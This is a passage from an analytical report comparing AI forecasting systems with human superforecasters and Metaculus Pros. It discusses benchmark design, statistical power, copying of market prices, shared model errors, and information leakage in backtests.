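A likely explanation is that the bots gained more from being combined. The Pros could read each other's forecasts before settling on their own, so each Pro's answer already contained some of what the others knew. The bots worked separately, and taking the median cancelled many of their individual mistakes. If so, the individual rankings also make the Pros look somewhat better than they should, because the Pros shared ideas and the bots didn't. Luck also affects individual rankings more than team comparisons, since individual scores vary more.

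Combining bots helps only if the bots are good. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, about as badly as the top ten had done in 2024. The Pros therefore tied with a carefully selected group of bots. A bot picked at random would probably forecast much worse than the Pros.

When the answer to a numerical question had to be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, some bots put all their probability on whole numbers and none on the fractions between them. Human forecasters couldn't do this because they had to draw a smooth curve on a screen, so the bots scored higher without knowing more about the subject. When Metaculus notices such a question, it changes the format to remove the advantage.

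### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, which Metaculus (2026) describes as its most popular tournament for humans. Bots can take part but can't win prizes. Each season has about fifty or sixty questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections.

Bots have risen quickly in the Cup. The best one came 25th in the season reported in June 2025. In the following season, a bot from the AI forecasting company Mantic came eighth out of 549 entrants, the first bot to reach the top ten. Alexander reports that in spring 2026, humans came first and second and a system from Preseen came third. By August 20, bots were first, fourth and fifth in the summer Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second, the first time one had won.

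This is compatible with a tie between the Pros and the bots. Suppose that the ten best entrants in a Cup are equally skilled, and five are people and five are AI systems. The AI systems would take both top places by luck alone in 22% of seasons. Humans would also take both in 22% of seasons, and they did so in spring.

The human competitors are also different. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) reproduces press coverage in which Ben Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, urged caution about Mantic's eighth place because there were only 60 questions and most of the entrants were amateurs.

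Many entrants also answer only a few questions, so a forecaster can rank high in the whole field with a mediocre performance. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, which put it in the top 3%. But it also came 33rd among the 54 people and bots who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group. The summer winner, however, also beat the entrants who had answered most of the questions.

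Some of the bots' success may come from persistence. To answer one Cup question, Preseen's system monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans, which few people would do for a hobby. Persistence is useful to anyone who needs a forecast, but it is different from judging the same evidence better. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls recent tournaments more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests, even though the company has done well in them.

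The next Metaculus Cup is scheduled to end on January 1, 2027 (Metaculus, 2026). If AI systems take the top places again, luck will be a less convincing explanation for their results.

### One system, a team or a median

People often say that AI has or hasn't caught up with "the best human forecasters", but these contests compare different things.

| Comparison | AI side | Human side | Same questions? |
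|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | One system | Median of a panel of superforecasters | No |
| Pro–bot contest, teams | Ten best bots combined | Ten Pros combined | Yes |
| Pro–bot contest, individuals | One bot | One Pro, who can see the others' forecasts | Yes |
| Metaculus Cup | One bot | One entrant, usually an amateur | Yes |

Combining forecasts usually improves them. Suppose one person gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. If they had averaged their forecasts and said 75%, they would have scored 0.0625. Taking the median helps in a similar way because it limits the effect of any one person's mistake.

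For this reason, a reader of the October 2025 results from Bastani and colleagues thought it a bit unfair to compare a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd. An AI system that matches the panel's median is probably better than most of the superforecasters on the panel. The comparison has since become fairer, because the leading AI entries now combine forecasts too. Cassi's entry uses several models, and xAI's averaged eight forecasts from a single model.

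The median may also understate the superforecasters' collective accuracy. Suppose five people each have a different piece of evidence that an event will happen, and each says 70%. Someone with all five pieces might reasonably say 90%, but the median is still 70%. Forecasting researchers sometimes correct for this by moving the combined forecast further from 50%, which they call extremising. Another reader asked what would happen if the institute extremised the human forecasts, and combined forecasts from several models. Depending on the answer, the human score to beat could be somewhat better than the one on the leaderboard.

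A government deciding whether to replace a panel of experts should compare AI with teams of human forecasters, but a comparison between one AI system and one good forecaster is more useful to a person who could never afford such a panel. According to Alexander, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so for most people an AI system that only tied with such a team would be a large improvement on what they have now.

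### How current the human forecasts are

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024, and the institute was still using those forecasts two years later. It acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters objected to relying on a single exercise from 2024.

The age of the forecasts could bias the comparison in either direction. On market questions, each side's score is measured against the market prices of its own time. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, today's AI systems face a harder standard than the superforecasters did, and the leaderboard understates how good they are. The reverse is true if prices have become less accurate. On dataset questions, the bias depends on how the performance of the older models connecting the two periods has changed over time.

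Human forecasters may have improved too. De Neufville notes that the best ones now use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. A superforecaster with a 2026 AI research assistant could well beat the same person in 2024. But if people rely heavily on AI, comparing humans with AI partly becomes a comparison of two ways of using AI.

The Pro–bot contest doesn't have this problem. The Pros answered the same questions as the bots in 2026, using whatever tools they normally use. The contest is therefore better evidence that AI has caught up, even though ForecastBench has many more questions. It's reassuring that two such different methods produced nearly the same result within a few months of each other.

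Metaculus selects its Pros partly for explaining their reasoning clearly, and there were only ten of them, so a tie with this team doesn't show that AI matches the best possible human team. All the questions in the spring contest also resolved within about five months.

### What would settle the comparison

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values instead of a single probability. If superforecasters and current AI systems answer the same questions in the same week, researchers can compare them directly instead of extrapolating from 2024.

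A convincing test should name its AI systems in advance or choose them using a separate set of questions as Metaculus does. Otherwise, the best of many entries will look better than it is. The test should also report both the score of the human panel's median forecast and the scores of typical members, so readers can see whether a system beats a superforecaster, a team of them, or neither.

Estimating the average to within 1 point would take far more questions than a single season of the Pro–bot contest provides. In spring 2026, 99 questions gave an interval of about 3.6 points on either side of the average. Halving the width of an interval requires four times as many questions, so narrowing this one to 1 point on either side would take about 1,300 questions if they varied as much as the spring ones. At about a hundred questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than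 four years, and the AI systems would be completely different by then. ForecastBench asks 500 questions every two weeks, so it could reach the same precision much faster if enough superforecasters were willing to answer them.

The mix of questions matters as much as the number. Good Judgment objects to market questions such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which anyone can study with a sports database. A better test would include a few hundred questions about new situations with little data and report those results separately, because an overall tie could hide a clear human lead on them.

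In November 2026, Alexander wrote that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions about whether something will happen. The contests with the strongest human opponents support "equals" better than "beats", and even a clear result would apply only to questions of this kind. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They were preparing a benchmark to measure the difference and expected to have better figures within a few months.

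## Whether the scores reflect independent forecasting skill

On ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard, AI systems receive the market's probability for each market question before making their own forecast, so a system that repeats it will score well without forecasting. Critics also suspect that many questions only require looking up data, that some leading systems are lucky, and that AI systems tend to make the same mistakes.

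### Repeating the price

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues at ForecastBench reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. The model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price.

Copying the market price scores well because the price is a good forecast. The organisers run their own basic models on the same questions with and without the price, and Dominus compared the results across 30 pairs of runs. The models scored 68.1 on the Brier Index with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than the 50 they would get by answering 50% every time. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' adjustments made the forecasts worse.

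These basic models have no search tools, so their results don't show how much the leading systems depend on prices. Dominus found that nine of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.99 with the price, and 77 had one above 0.95. One anonymous entry among the top 30 was within half a point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. Half of the market questions have prices below 5% or above 95%, and independent forecasters will often agree when the answer is nearly certain, so this closeness suggests copying but doesn't establish it.

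### The copier line

Dominus's analysis, published in August 2026, relies on how ForecastBench scores market questions. A system's adjusted score is its Brier score minus the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 80%, the system forecast 90% and the event happened, the adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, which is better than the market. Anyone who copies that day's price gets exactly zero. Dominus calls the corresponding leaderboard score the copier line.

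There are two such lines because there are two prices. The price in the prompt is ten days old when forecasts are due and is slightly less accurate than the newer one, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.077. Copying the older price scores 70.9 on the Brier Index, and copying the newer one scores 72.3. In August, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries were at or below the lower line.

To check how much of this was luck, Dominus took the 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions and bootstrapped an interval for each one's average adjusted score. Because some forecasters will seem to beat the market by chance in so many tests, Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false findings to 5% of the total. After the correction, 442 forecasters scored worse than the market price and none scored better.

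The test uses the newer price, although Dominus describes this as losing to the price the forecasters were given. A system that copied the number in its prompt would score about 0.008 worse than zero, and with enough questions it would join the 442. The test is therefore a little harsher than that description suggests, at least for models without search tools. Outside teams could have used the newer price, because they download the questions on the due date and have 24 hours to answer them with any information they like, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. A program could look up that day's prices, and Good Judgment suspects some do.

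Only two forecasters came close to a convincing lead over the market.

| Forecaster | Average adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Neither result is significant after the correction. About 90 forecasters remain once those who clearly lost to the market are excluded, and luck alone would put roughly two of them significantly ahead of it. Dominus still thinks it is fair to read these two results without the correction, because other people had named both forecasters before the analysis. That reasoning is sound for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out its system in July for scoring so well on many of the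 same questions.

The superforecasters' figure rests on only 57 resolved questions, on which their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. They also had the market price, and one of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Dominus checked whether their mix of questions made the market easier to beat, and found that adjusting for it changed their score by less than 0.001. The superforecasters probably did add something to the price, but 57 questions are too few to be sure.

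The institute replied to Dominus that tournament systems can use tools, so the price on the due date is the right standard for them. Its documents also say that forecasters should rank above the market only if they outperform it. Dominus accepts that the institute disclosed the effect of showing prices first, and blames people who quote the scores without mentioning that effect.

### What a forecast adds to the price

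A system's forecasts can score worse than the market price and still contain information that the price lacks. Suppose a system uses local newspapers that traders ignore but is badly overconfident. Its score may be poor, but a trader who took its forecasts into account could still predict outcomes better than the price alone does.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting developer Vaticinus, tests whether a model's forecasts add information to the market price. It first fits a formula that predicts outcomes from the price, then adds the model's forecast to the formula and measures how much the average logarithmic score improves. Because adding any number, even a random one, improves the fit a little, the study subtracts the improvement that noise would produce.

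Over 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, the models' remaining gain was about 0.001, which is too small to matter, and newer models did no better than older ones. The superforecasters' remaining gain was about 0.09 in the only round with published human forecasts. A gain of 0.09 means that the formula typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 9% higher than before (55% instead of 50%, say).

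The study mostly covers the basic models that the organisers run. Systems from outside teams with search tools did somewhat better, but that result is fragile, according to the study. The human figure comes from 23 people and 56 questions. So there is good evidence that a language model with a simple prompt adds almost nothing to a market price, but very little evidence about whether a system like Cassi's adds more.

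The Financial Times tested an AI forecasting system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment, the system did about as well as the market and, in its explanations, cited heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI system's was at times below 90%. But a correct forecast made at 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by less than 0.01. The Fed also holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test can't have included many more than a dozen decisions.

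Copying market prices can't fully explain the AI systems' scores on ForecastBench, because in May they matched the superforecasters on the dataset questions, which have no market price to copy. In its own contest, Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, and the bots still nearly tied the Pros. However, the bots could search the web and may have found prices for the same events on betting sites.

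Forecasters who want the best available probability are right to check the market price first, as the superforecasters did. But some questions have no market, such as whether a small supplier will go bankrupt. A company asking that question needs a system that can forecast without a price, and ForecastBench's market scores don't show whether a system can.

### Whether market questions test judgment

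The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of humanlike skill in some ways. It agrees with Good Judgment that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, whereas market questions are more often about one-off events with no data series to extrapolate.

Good Judgment regards many market questions as dataset questions "in market clothing", such as those about commodity prices on a given date or casualties in ongoing conflicts.

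Good Judgment is right about commodity prices, but its point about casualties is less convincing. The number of soldiers killed in a border conflict may come from a database, but forecasting it still requires judging whether two governments will fight. Good Judgment also gives examples rather than a count, so it is unclear how many market questions are look-ups. The large share of nearly certain questions may be a bigger weakness. When the price is already 2%, almost every sensible forecaster gets almost the same score, so the question is a poor test of skill.

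Good Judgment also objects that ForecastBench asks only yes/no questions. Metaculus asks several kinds, and in spring 2026 it found that the bot team trailed the Pros by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on numerical ones. There were only 9 multiple-choice and 21 numerical questions, so the order may be luck, but there is no sign that the bots can only handle yes/no questions. Metaculus's staff also write their questions by hand, so the near-tie there doesn't depend on ForecastBench's templates.

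### How much topic and wording matter

Karkar and Chopra found that, without news articles, the four models they tested averaged about 85% accuracy on geopolitics questions and 47% on finance questions. With 25 questions per subject, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. But accuracy here measures only whether the model's Yes or No was correct, so if most of the geopolitics questions asked about dramatic events that didn't happen, a model could do well by nearly always answering No.

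Giving the models news articles had different effects depending on the model and topic. GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rose from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment fell from 68% to 40%. Over all 150 questions, GPT-5 got five more right with news, and the other three models got slightly fewer.

The models' written reasoning suggests why news sometimes made forecasts worse. One question was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13, 2025. A model first predicted No, which was correct, on the grounds that the index had been struggling to pass 6,000. It switched to Yes after reading articles about record highs and analysts' raised targets. Another question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. A confident, correct No became a wrong Yes because of headlines that such tariffs were likely.

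There is less evidence on the effect of wording. The acronym MATS misled one model, but the experiment compared answers with and without news, not answers to different wordings of the same question, so it can't show how much rewording matters. Current systems may also be better at ignoring rumours. But an overall score is an average over subjects, so someone who wants to use a system for finance should check its record on finance.

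### How many questions a small gap needs

In January 2026, the best AI systems on ForecastBench trailed the superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points. How many questions would it take to show that a gap of this size is real?

The answer depends on how much the difference between the two forecasters' scores varies from question to question. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.15. A common standard is to test at the 5% level and to want an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The number of questions is then

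n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.017)² ≈ 610.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The required number grows with the square of the standard deviation and shrinks with the square of the gap.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Gap of 0.017 | Gap of 0.010 | Gap of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | 115 | 330 | 1,330 |
| 0.15 | 610 | 1,770 | 7,060 |

The first row shows how much the assumption matters. The interval Dominus gives for the superforecasters' lead over the market implies a standard deviation of only about 0.065. The superforecasters had seen the market price and often stayed near it, so the two scores seldom differed by much. Forecasters who work separately will usually differ more, so 0.15 is a more cautious guess for them.

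The superforecasters answered 57 market questions that have resolved. With a standard deviation of 0.15, that many questions would give only about a one in seven chance of detecting a gap of 0.017. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is only 0.005, with a standard error of about 0.012, so it could easily be due to luck.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but ForecastBench collects up to eight forecasts on each dataset question, for different dates. If a share price jumps in the first week, the jump will probably affect all eight results. If the eight results on each question had a correlation of 0.5, it would take about 2,750 forecasts to provide as much information as 610 independent questions.

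Small live tests have the same difficulty. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes a trial that compared the AIA Forecaster, an AI system, with market prices on 64 questions, which the system's developers said were too few to distinguish their performance. On the assumptions above, a test of 64 questions can reliably detect only a gap of about 0.05, which is two and a half times the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

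An average can also hide a pattern that takes fewer questions to detect. In the spring Pro–bot contest, the Pros had the better score on 64% of the 99 questions. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The Pros were usually a little closer to the truth, but the average was nearly level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

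### Several entries and lucky leaders

A leaderboard's top score partly reflects luck, and the effect grows with the number of entries. If all entries are equally good and each is scored on 610 independent questions, with the same standard deviation of 0.15 in scores on individual questions, luck moves each entry's average by about 0.006. The luckiest of three entries will typically score 0.005 better than its skill warrants, and the luckiest of ten 0.009 better. With a hundred entries the figure is 0.015, so luck alone would account for almost the whole gap of 0.017.

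A team can improve its chances by entering several versions of its system. If thirty entries are equally good, a team with one of them has a 1 in 30 chance of finishing first, and a team with three has a 1 in 10 chance. An entry exactly as good as the superforecasters has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than them in a standard test. With ten such entries, the chance that at least one does is 22%.

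ForecastBench lets a team enter several systems, as Torchcast and xAI have done. Metaculus allowed only one bot per person or team in its 2024 tournament, but by spring 2026 two of its top five bots were from Preseen.

These figures overstate how far luck separates similar entries. Three versions of one system will mostly be lucky or unlucky on the same questions, and shared luck doesn't change their order. If three-quarters of the variance in scores is common to every entry, the leads due to luck are half as large as those given above.

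A higher rank is sometimes only weak evidence of greater skill. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots on one model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools. Their scores were so close that noise could explain all the differences. Metaculus ranks bots by total score because a bot that answers few questions can get a high average by luck. FutureSearch's bot had one of the five best averages but finished 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions.

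Leads that come from luck tend to fade as more questions resolve. Good Judgment notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by mid-April. The main leaderboard's 50-day wait helps, but on market questions, about three in ten entries that are in the top quarter when the wait ends later drop out of it.

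By July, however, 17 entries were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. Luck could easily explain one entry's brief lead, but it is a poor explanation for so many at once unless most of them were lucky on the same questions.

### Errors that AI systems share

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether different companies' models make different mistakes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a 70% forecast for something that didn't happen has an error of +0.7. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. All three models also overestimated the probability of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

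Some models had probably seen some of the answers in training, but removing 154 suspicious questions left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise, and says that errors among people in a crowd usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

The contrast between models and people is probably exaggerated. Suppose every question is a coin flip, and two forecasters miss the true 50% by independent random amounts, typically 15 points. Their errors, measured as Spiro measures them, would have a correlation of 0.92 because both forecasts are compared with the same outcomes. So a high correlation doesn't by itself show that two models reason alike. The figures for people also come from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions. A fairer test would measure human forecasters in the same way on the same questions.

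For averaging, though, the reason for the correlation doesn't matter. If k equally good forecasters have errors with correlation r, the Brier score of their average forecast is roughly the individual score multiplied by

r + (1 − r)/k.

When the models' errors correlate at r = 0.77, averaging three models improves the score by about 15%. Averaging more can't improve it by more than 23%, so adding a fourth or fifth similar model is hardly worthwhile.

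The Metaculus contests fit this pattern. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. The differences among these small teams were too small to distinguish from noise, but the first few bots seem to have produced nearly all of the gain.

Bot builders have responded by looking for models that make different mistakes. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the builder of one leading open-source bot added Grok for this reason. Mantic tried combining Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 with an open model it had trained itself, but hadn't yet used the combination in a live contest.

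Shared errors make agreement between systems less informative, including the agreement between Alexander's two AI forecasters about respiratory infections in 2040. Any single system's score already counts every mistake, so shared errors don't make it wrong.

Shared errors could also spread to market prices if traders rely on the same models. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but the general movement towards the correct answer explained nearly all of this shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and it covered a period when few forecasters can have been using AI much.

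### Forecasting without the price

Hiding the market price from a model is the clearest way to separate skill from copying. ForecastBench's baseline leaderboard already does this for models without tools. Bastani and colleagues found that scores on its market questions were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year, more than twice as fast as on the tournament leaderboard. So the models' own forecasting was getting better, though from a low starting level. But the institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard, which never included the systems that now compete with superforecasters.

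Systems that search the web are harder to test because they can copy market prices. Bastani and colleagues expected that models would eventually find prediction markets without being told to. To prevent this, organisers would have to block betting and forecasting sites, along with news articles that quote the odds. A simpler method is to write new questions that no market covers and open a market on them only after collecting the forecasts, so that the models have no price to copy.

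Superforecasters should answer the same questions under the same conditions, because they also used prices in 2024. If AI systems still score as well as the superforecasters, copying explains little of the systems' success. On the assumptions above, detecting a gap of 0.017 would take at least 610 questions. The organisers should choose questions whose answers are far from certain.

Once the market had opened, evaluators could combine each forecast with the price and check whether the combination was more accurate than the price alone. This would give credit to a system that is less accurate than the market overall but captures information that traders miss.

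## Waiting for answers, and testing on past events instead

Organisers can't score a forecast until its question resolves. This wait, called resolution lag, delays results about new AI systems and slows down the people who build them. Researchers have tried to get round it by writing many more questions that resolve soon, and by testing AI on events that are already over.

### What the wait costs

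ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard requires at least 225 resolved dataset questions, so systems typically wait about ten days to join it, compared with 50 days for the main leaderboard.

New models can come out faster than that. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as a September 2026 release, and *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) dates GPT-6.1 Sol to September 29. Even a team that entered GPT-6 Sol on September 1 would not have appeared on the main leaderboard until late October, about three weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol came out.

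A developer who tries one change at a time and waits 50 days for each result gets about seven results a year. Each result also comes from different questions, so a better score may only mean the questions were easier. Running the old and new versions on the same questions avoids this, but the developer then has to choose the versions before the wait begins. Training on outcomes is harder still, because a model needs a great many scored forecasts to learn from. This is why *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers live questions impractical for training.

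The wait also affects which questions people ask. A question that resolves next year can't help rank this month's model, so organisers favour questions that resolve within days or weeks. ForecastGym, for example, takes only questions that close within 14 days. Most questions that close that soon are about sport, which made up 95.5% of the candidate questions from Polymarket and 92.2% of those from Kalshi, another prediction market. Tao and colleagues set quotas for variety, but 109 of their 150 questions were still about sport or culture.

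Scoring only the questions that have resolved so far can also bias the results. Questions like the one about a Moon landing before 2030 can resolve early only as Yes, so forecasters who overestimate the chance of such events will look good at first and score worse as the deadlines pass.

### Writing and resolving questions automatically

Organisers can shorten the wait for answers by asking more questions that resolve soon. Good questions take people a lot of time to write, and programs that fill in templates produce many similar ones. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from FutureSearch that uses language models with web access to write questions on varied subjects and resolve them later.

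The system started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, plus a revenue forecast for each company in the S&P 500. A model read each text, searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions. Another model turned each rough question into a precise one with resolution criteria, which produced 14,073 questions. Further models then checked whether each question was worth asking, whether it was ambiguous and whether a program could resolve it. Only questions with the top rating on all three passed, and 1,499 remained after the system removed duplicates.

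The system wrote the questions around the start of October 2025, to resolve between October 15 and the end of the year. In January 2026, three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. They gave different answers to 131 questions, so an agent based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 answered those too.

An expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions, chosen at random, by hand. Three should have been annulled because their named sources had not published the necessary data. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that about 96% of the questions were valid, with a 95% interval of roughly 92% to 99%. On Metaculus, where people write the questions, about 92% are valid by the same measure. The automatic resolver answered two of the 100 questions incorrectly and failed to annul two others, so its estimated accuracy is about 95%, with an interval of 90% to 98%.

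Even valid questions can be poor. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions, accepting about three-quarters, calling 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejecting 8% as flawed. Gemini 3 Pro, the model behind the resolver, was also the best forecaster in the study, with the lowest Brier score (0.134, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5). If Gemini misreads a question the same way when forecasting and resolving, the error improves its score. There are so few errors that this probably explains little of the gap, but a resolver built on a different model would remove the doubt.

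Checking an answer by hand took 13 minutes on average, so resolving all 1,499 questions that way would have taken about 325 hours. If the difference between two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, as assumed earlier, 1,499 independent questions are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.011 Brier points. These questions weren't fully independent, though, since 121 of them were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza. The results still took three and a half months to arrive.

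The study also tried a way to score new models on old questions. In October, it collected and saved research on every question, and each model then forecast from the saved notes. Gemini 3 Pro came out after this research was finished, but it could still forecast from GPT-5's notes as if it were October.

### How a backtest works

Backtesting takes this idea further. One of Wang and colleagues' questions shows the steps.

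1. Choose a question that has already resolved. This one asked whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the first quarter.
2. Set a cutoff date, in this case July 1, 2026. The quarter had just ended, but the Office for National Statistics didn't publish its estimate until August 13.
3. Limit the model to documents that were public before the cutoff, either by freezing a collection of old pages or by filtering the live web.
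4. Ask the model for a probability.
5. Score it immediately against the known outcome.

A backtest lets every model answer the same questions, and lets a developer test a change the same day. It can also supply training data. When Ye and colleagues trained a model on forecasts about earlier events, its scores on later events improved.

Backtesting is much less useful for long horizons, because the events must fall between the end of the model's training and the present. Wang and colleagues list April 2026 as the training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A backtest of that model in early December 2026 can therefore cover only about seven months. A model from 2021 could take a five-year test, but its results would provide little evidence about current models.

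### How later information gets in

Leakage occurs when information from after the cutoff reaches the model. Paleka and colleagues show that it can happen through training, web pages, search engines and the choice of questions.

A model's stated training cutoff is only an estimate. Developers publish it as a warning to users and don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15 of that year. This may not have been leakage, because a visit was already under discussion in October and the date could have been a guess.

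Using only events after the model's release is safest, but it brings back much of the wait. A quicker way to check whether a model has memorized the answers is to test it without any documents. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested came out after the July 1 cutoff. Without documents, the best of them scored 55 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50. It clearly hadn't memorized most of the answers, though it could have memorized a few.

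Web pages can change while keeping their original dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result had a January date but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Financial pages often cause the same problem. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), Chai, Zheng and colleagues asked a model for the highest price of Apple's shares on January 23, 2026. The model gave the exact answer, $249.41, in all three trials with unrestricted web access, but its answers ranged from $250.90 to $252.40 when the researchers filtered out later information.

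Search engines can leak information about later events even when every page they return is old, because today's ranking software reflects what turned out to matter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology were prominent. A model that sees such results could infer that something important is about to happen there.

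The questions can also give away answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, and a researcher uses the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been resolved by 2025 only if she had died, making the answer No. A model can infer this from the question's inclusion in the backtest, without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this kind of flaw.

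Newer backtests can also include questions whose early resolution reveals the answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a Polymarket question on whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by September 30, 2026. All their Polymarket questions had resolved by September 16, and this one could have resolved that early only if the answer was Yes.

Questions written from later news are worse, because some would never have occurred to anyone beforehand. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the dataset's questions were similarly specific, though they call this estimate subjective. Even simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes/no questions correctly. News also leaves out failures. A company that closes in January gets little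 coverage afterwards, so nobody writes a question about its September revenue, which would be zero.

Researchers can fix this by keeping only questions whose deadlines have passed, so that either answer was possible. They also need to choose questions without looking at the outcomes. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2026 backtest called Hindcast kept only markets where earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won, which makes Reddit look like a much better guide to the future than it is.

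### How much leakage raises scores

ForecastGym provides the clearest measurement. Tao and colleagues saved search results while questions were still open. After the questions resolved, they repeated the searches for 60 of them, using each search service's own date filter. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from each set of results.

| Search results | Questions where results nearly gave the outcome | Brier score |
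|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while the question was open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, searched later with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched later with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, searched later with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% for the saved results comes mostly from false alarms and from facts that were already public. Across all 144 scored questions, the market price had a Brier score of 0.176, and Gemini with Tavily's saved results had 0.218. So a search service's date filter can make a model look far better than the market when it is clearly worse.

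A language model that checks every page works much better than a date filter, but some leaks still get through. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that about 1.5% of search results leaked after four layers of defence. If a system reads 50 results for a question and leaks are independent, it has a 53% chance of seeing at least one. Leaks probably cluster on a few questions, which would lower that chance, and many leaks don't reveal the answer.

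Leaks matter more for comparisons when systems read different amounts. In Wang and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's searches returned about eight times as many web pages as Claude Opus 5.5's. At the same leakage rate per page, DeepSeek's results would contain about eight times as many leaks, which could make it look more skilled than it is. The effect seems to have been small here. Wang and colleagues also ran both models on an archive of pages saved before the cutoff, which can't contain later information. Replacing the archive with filtered web search raised DeepSeek's Brier Index by 1.2 points and Claude's by 0.9, and some of those gains must come from legitimate pages that the archive lacked.

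### How the replay systems differ

Several systems now replay past events for AI forecasters. FutureSearch's Bench to the Future, from 2025, gives models a frozen collection of web pages. For its second version, the developers collected pages on each question while it was open, so the text can't contain the outcome. However, Tao and colleagues point out that live Google searches still decide the order in which a model sees the stored pages, so the ranking can leak information. The developers also have to plan each new set of questions in advance, and the model can't read anything they didn't collect.

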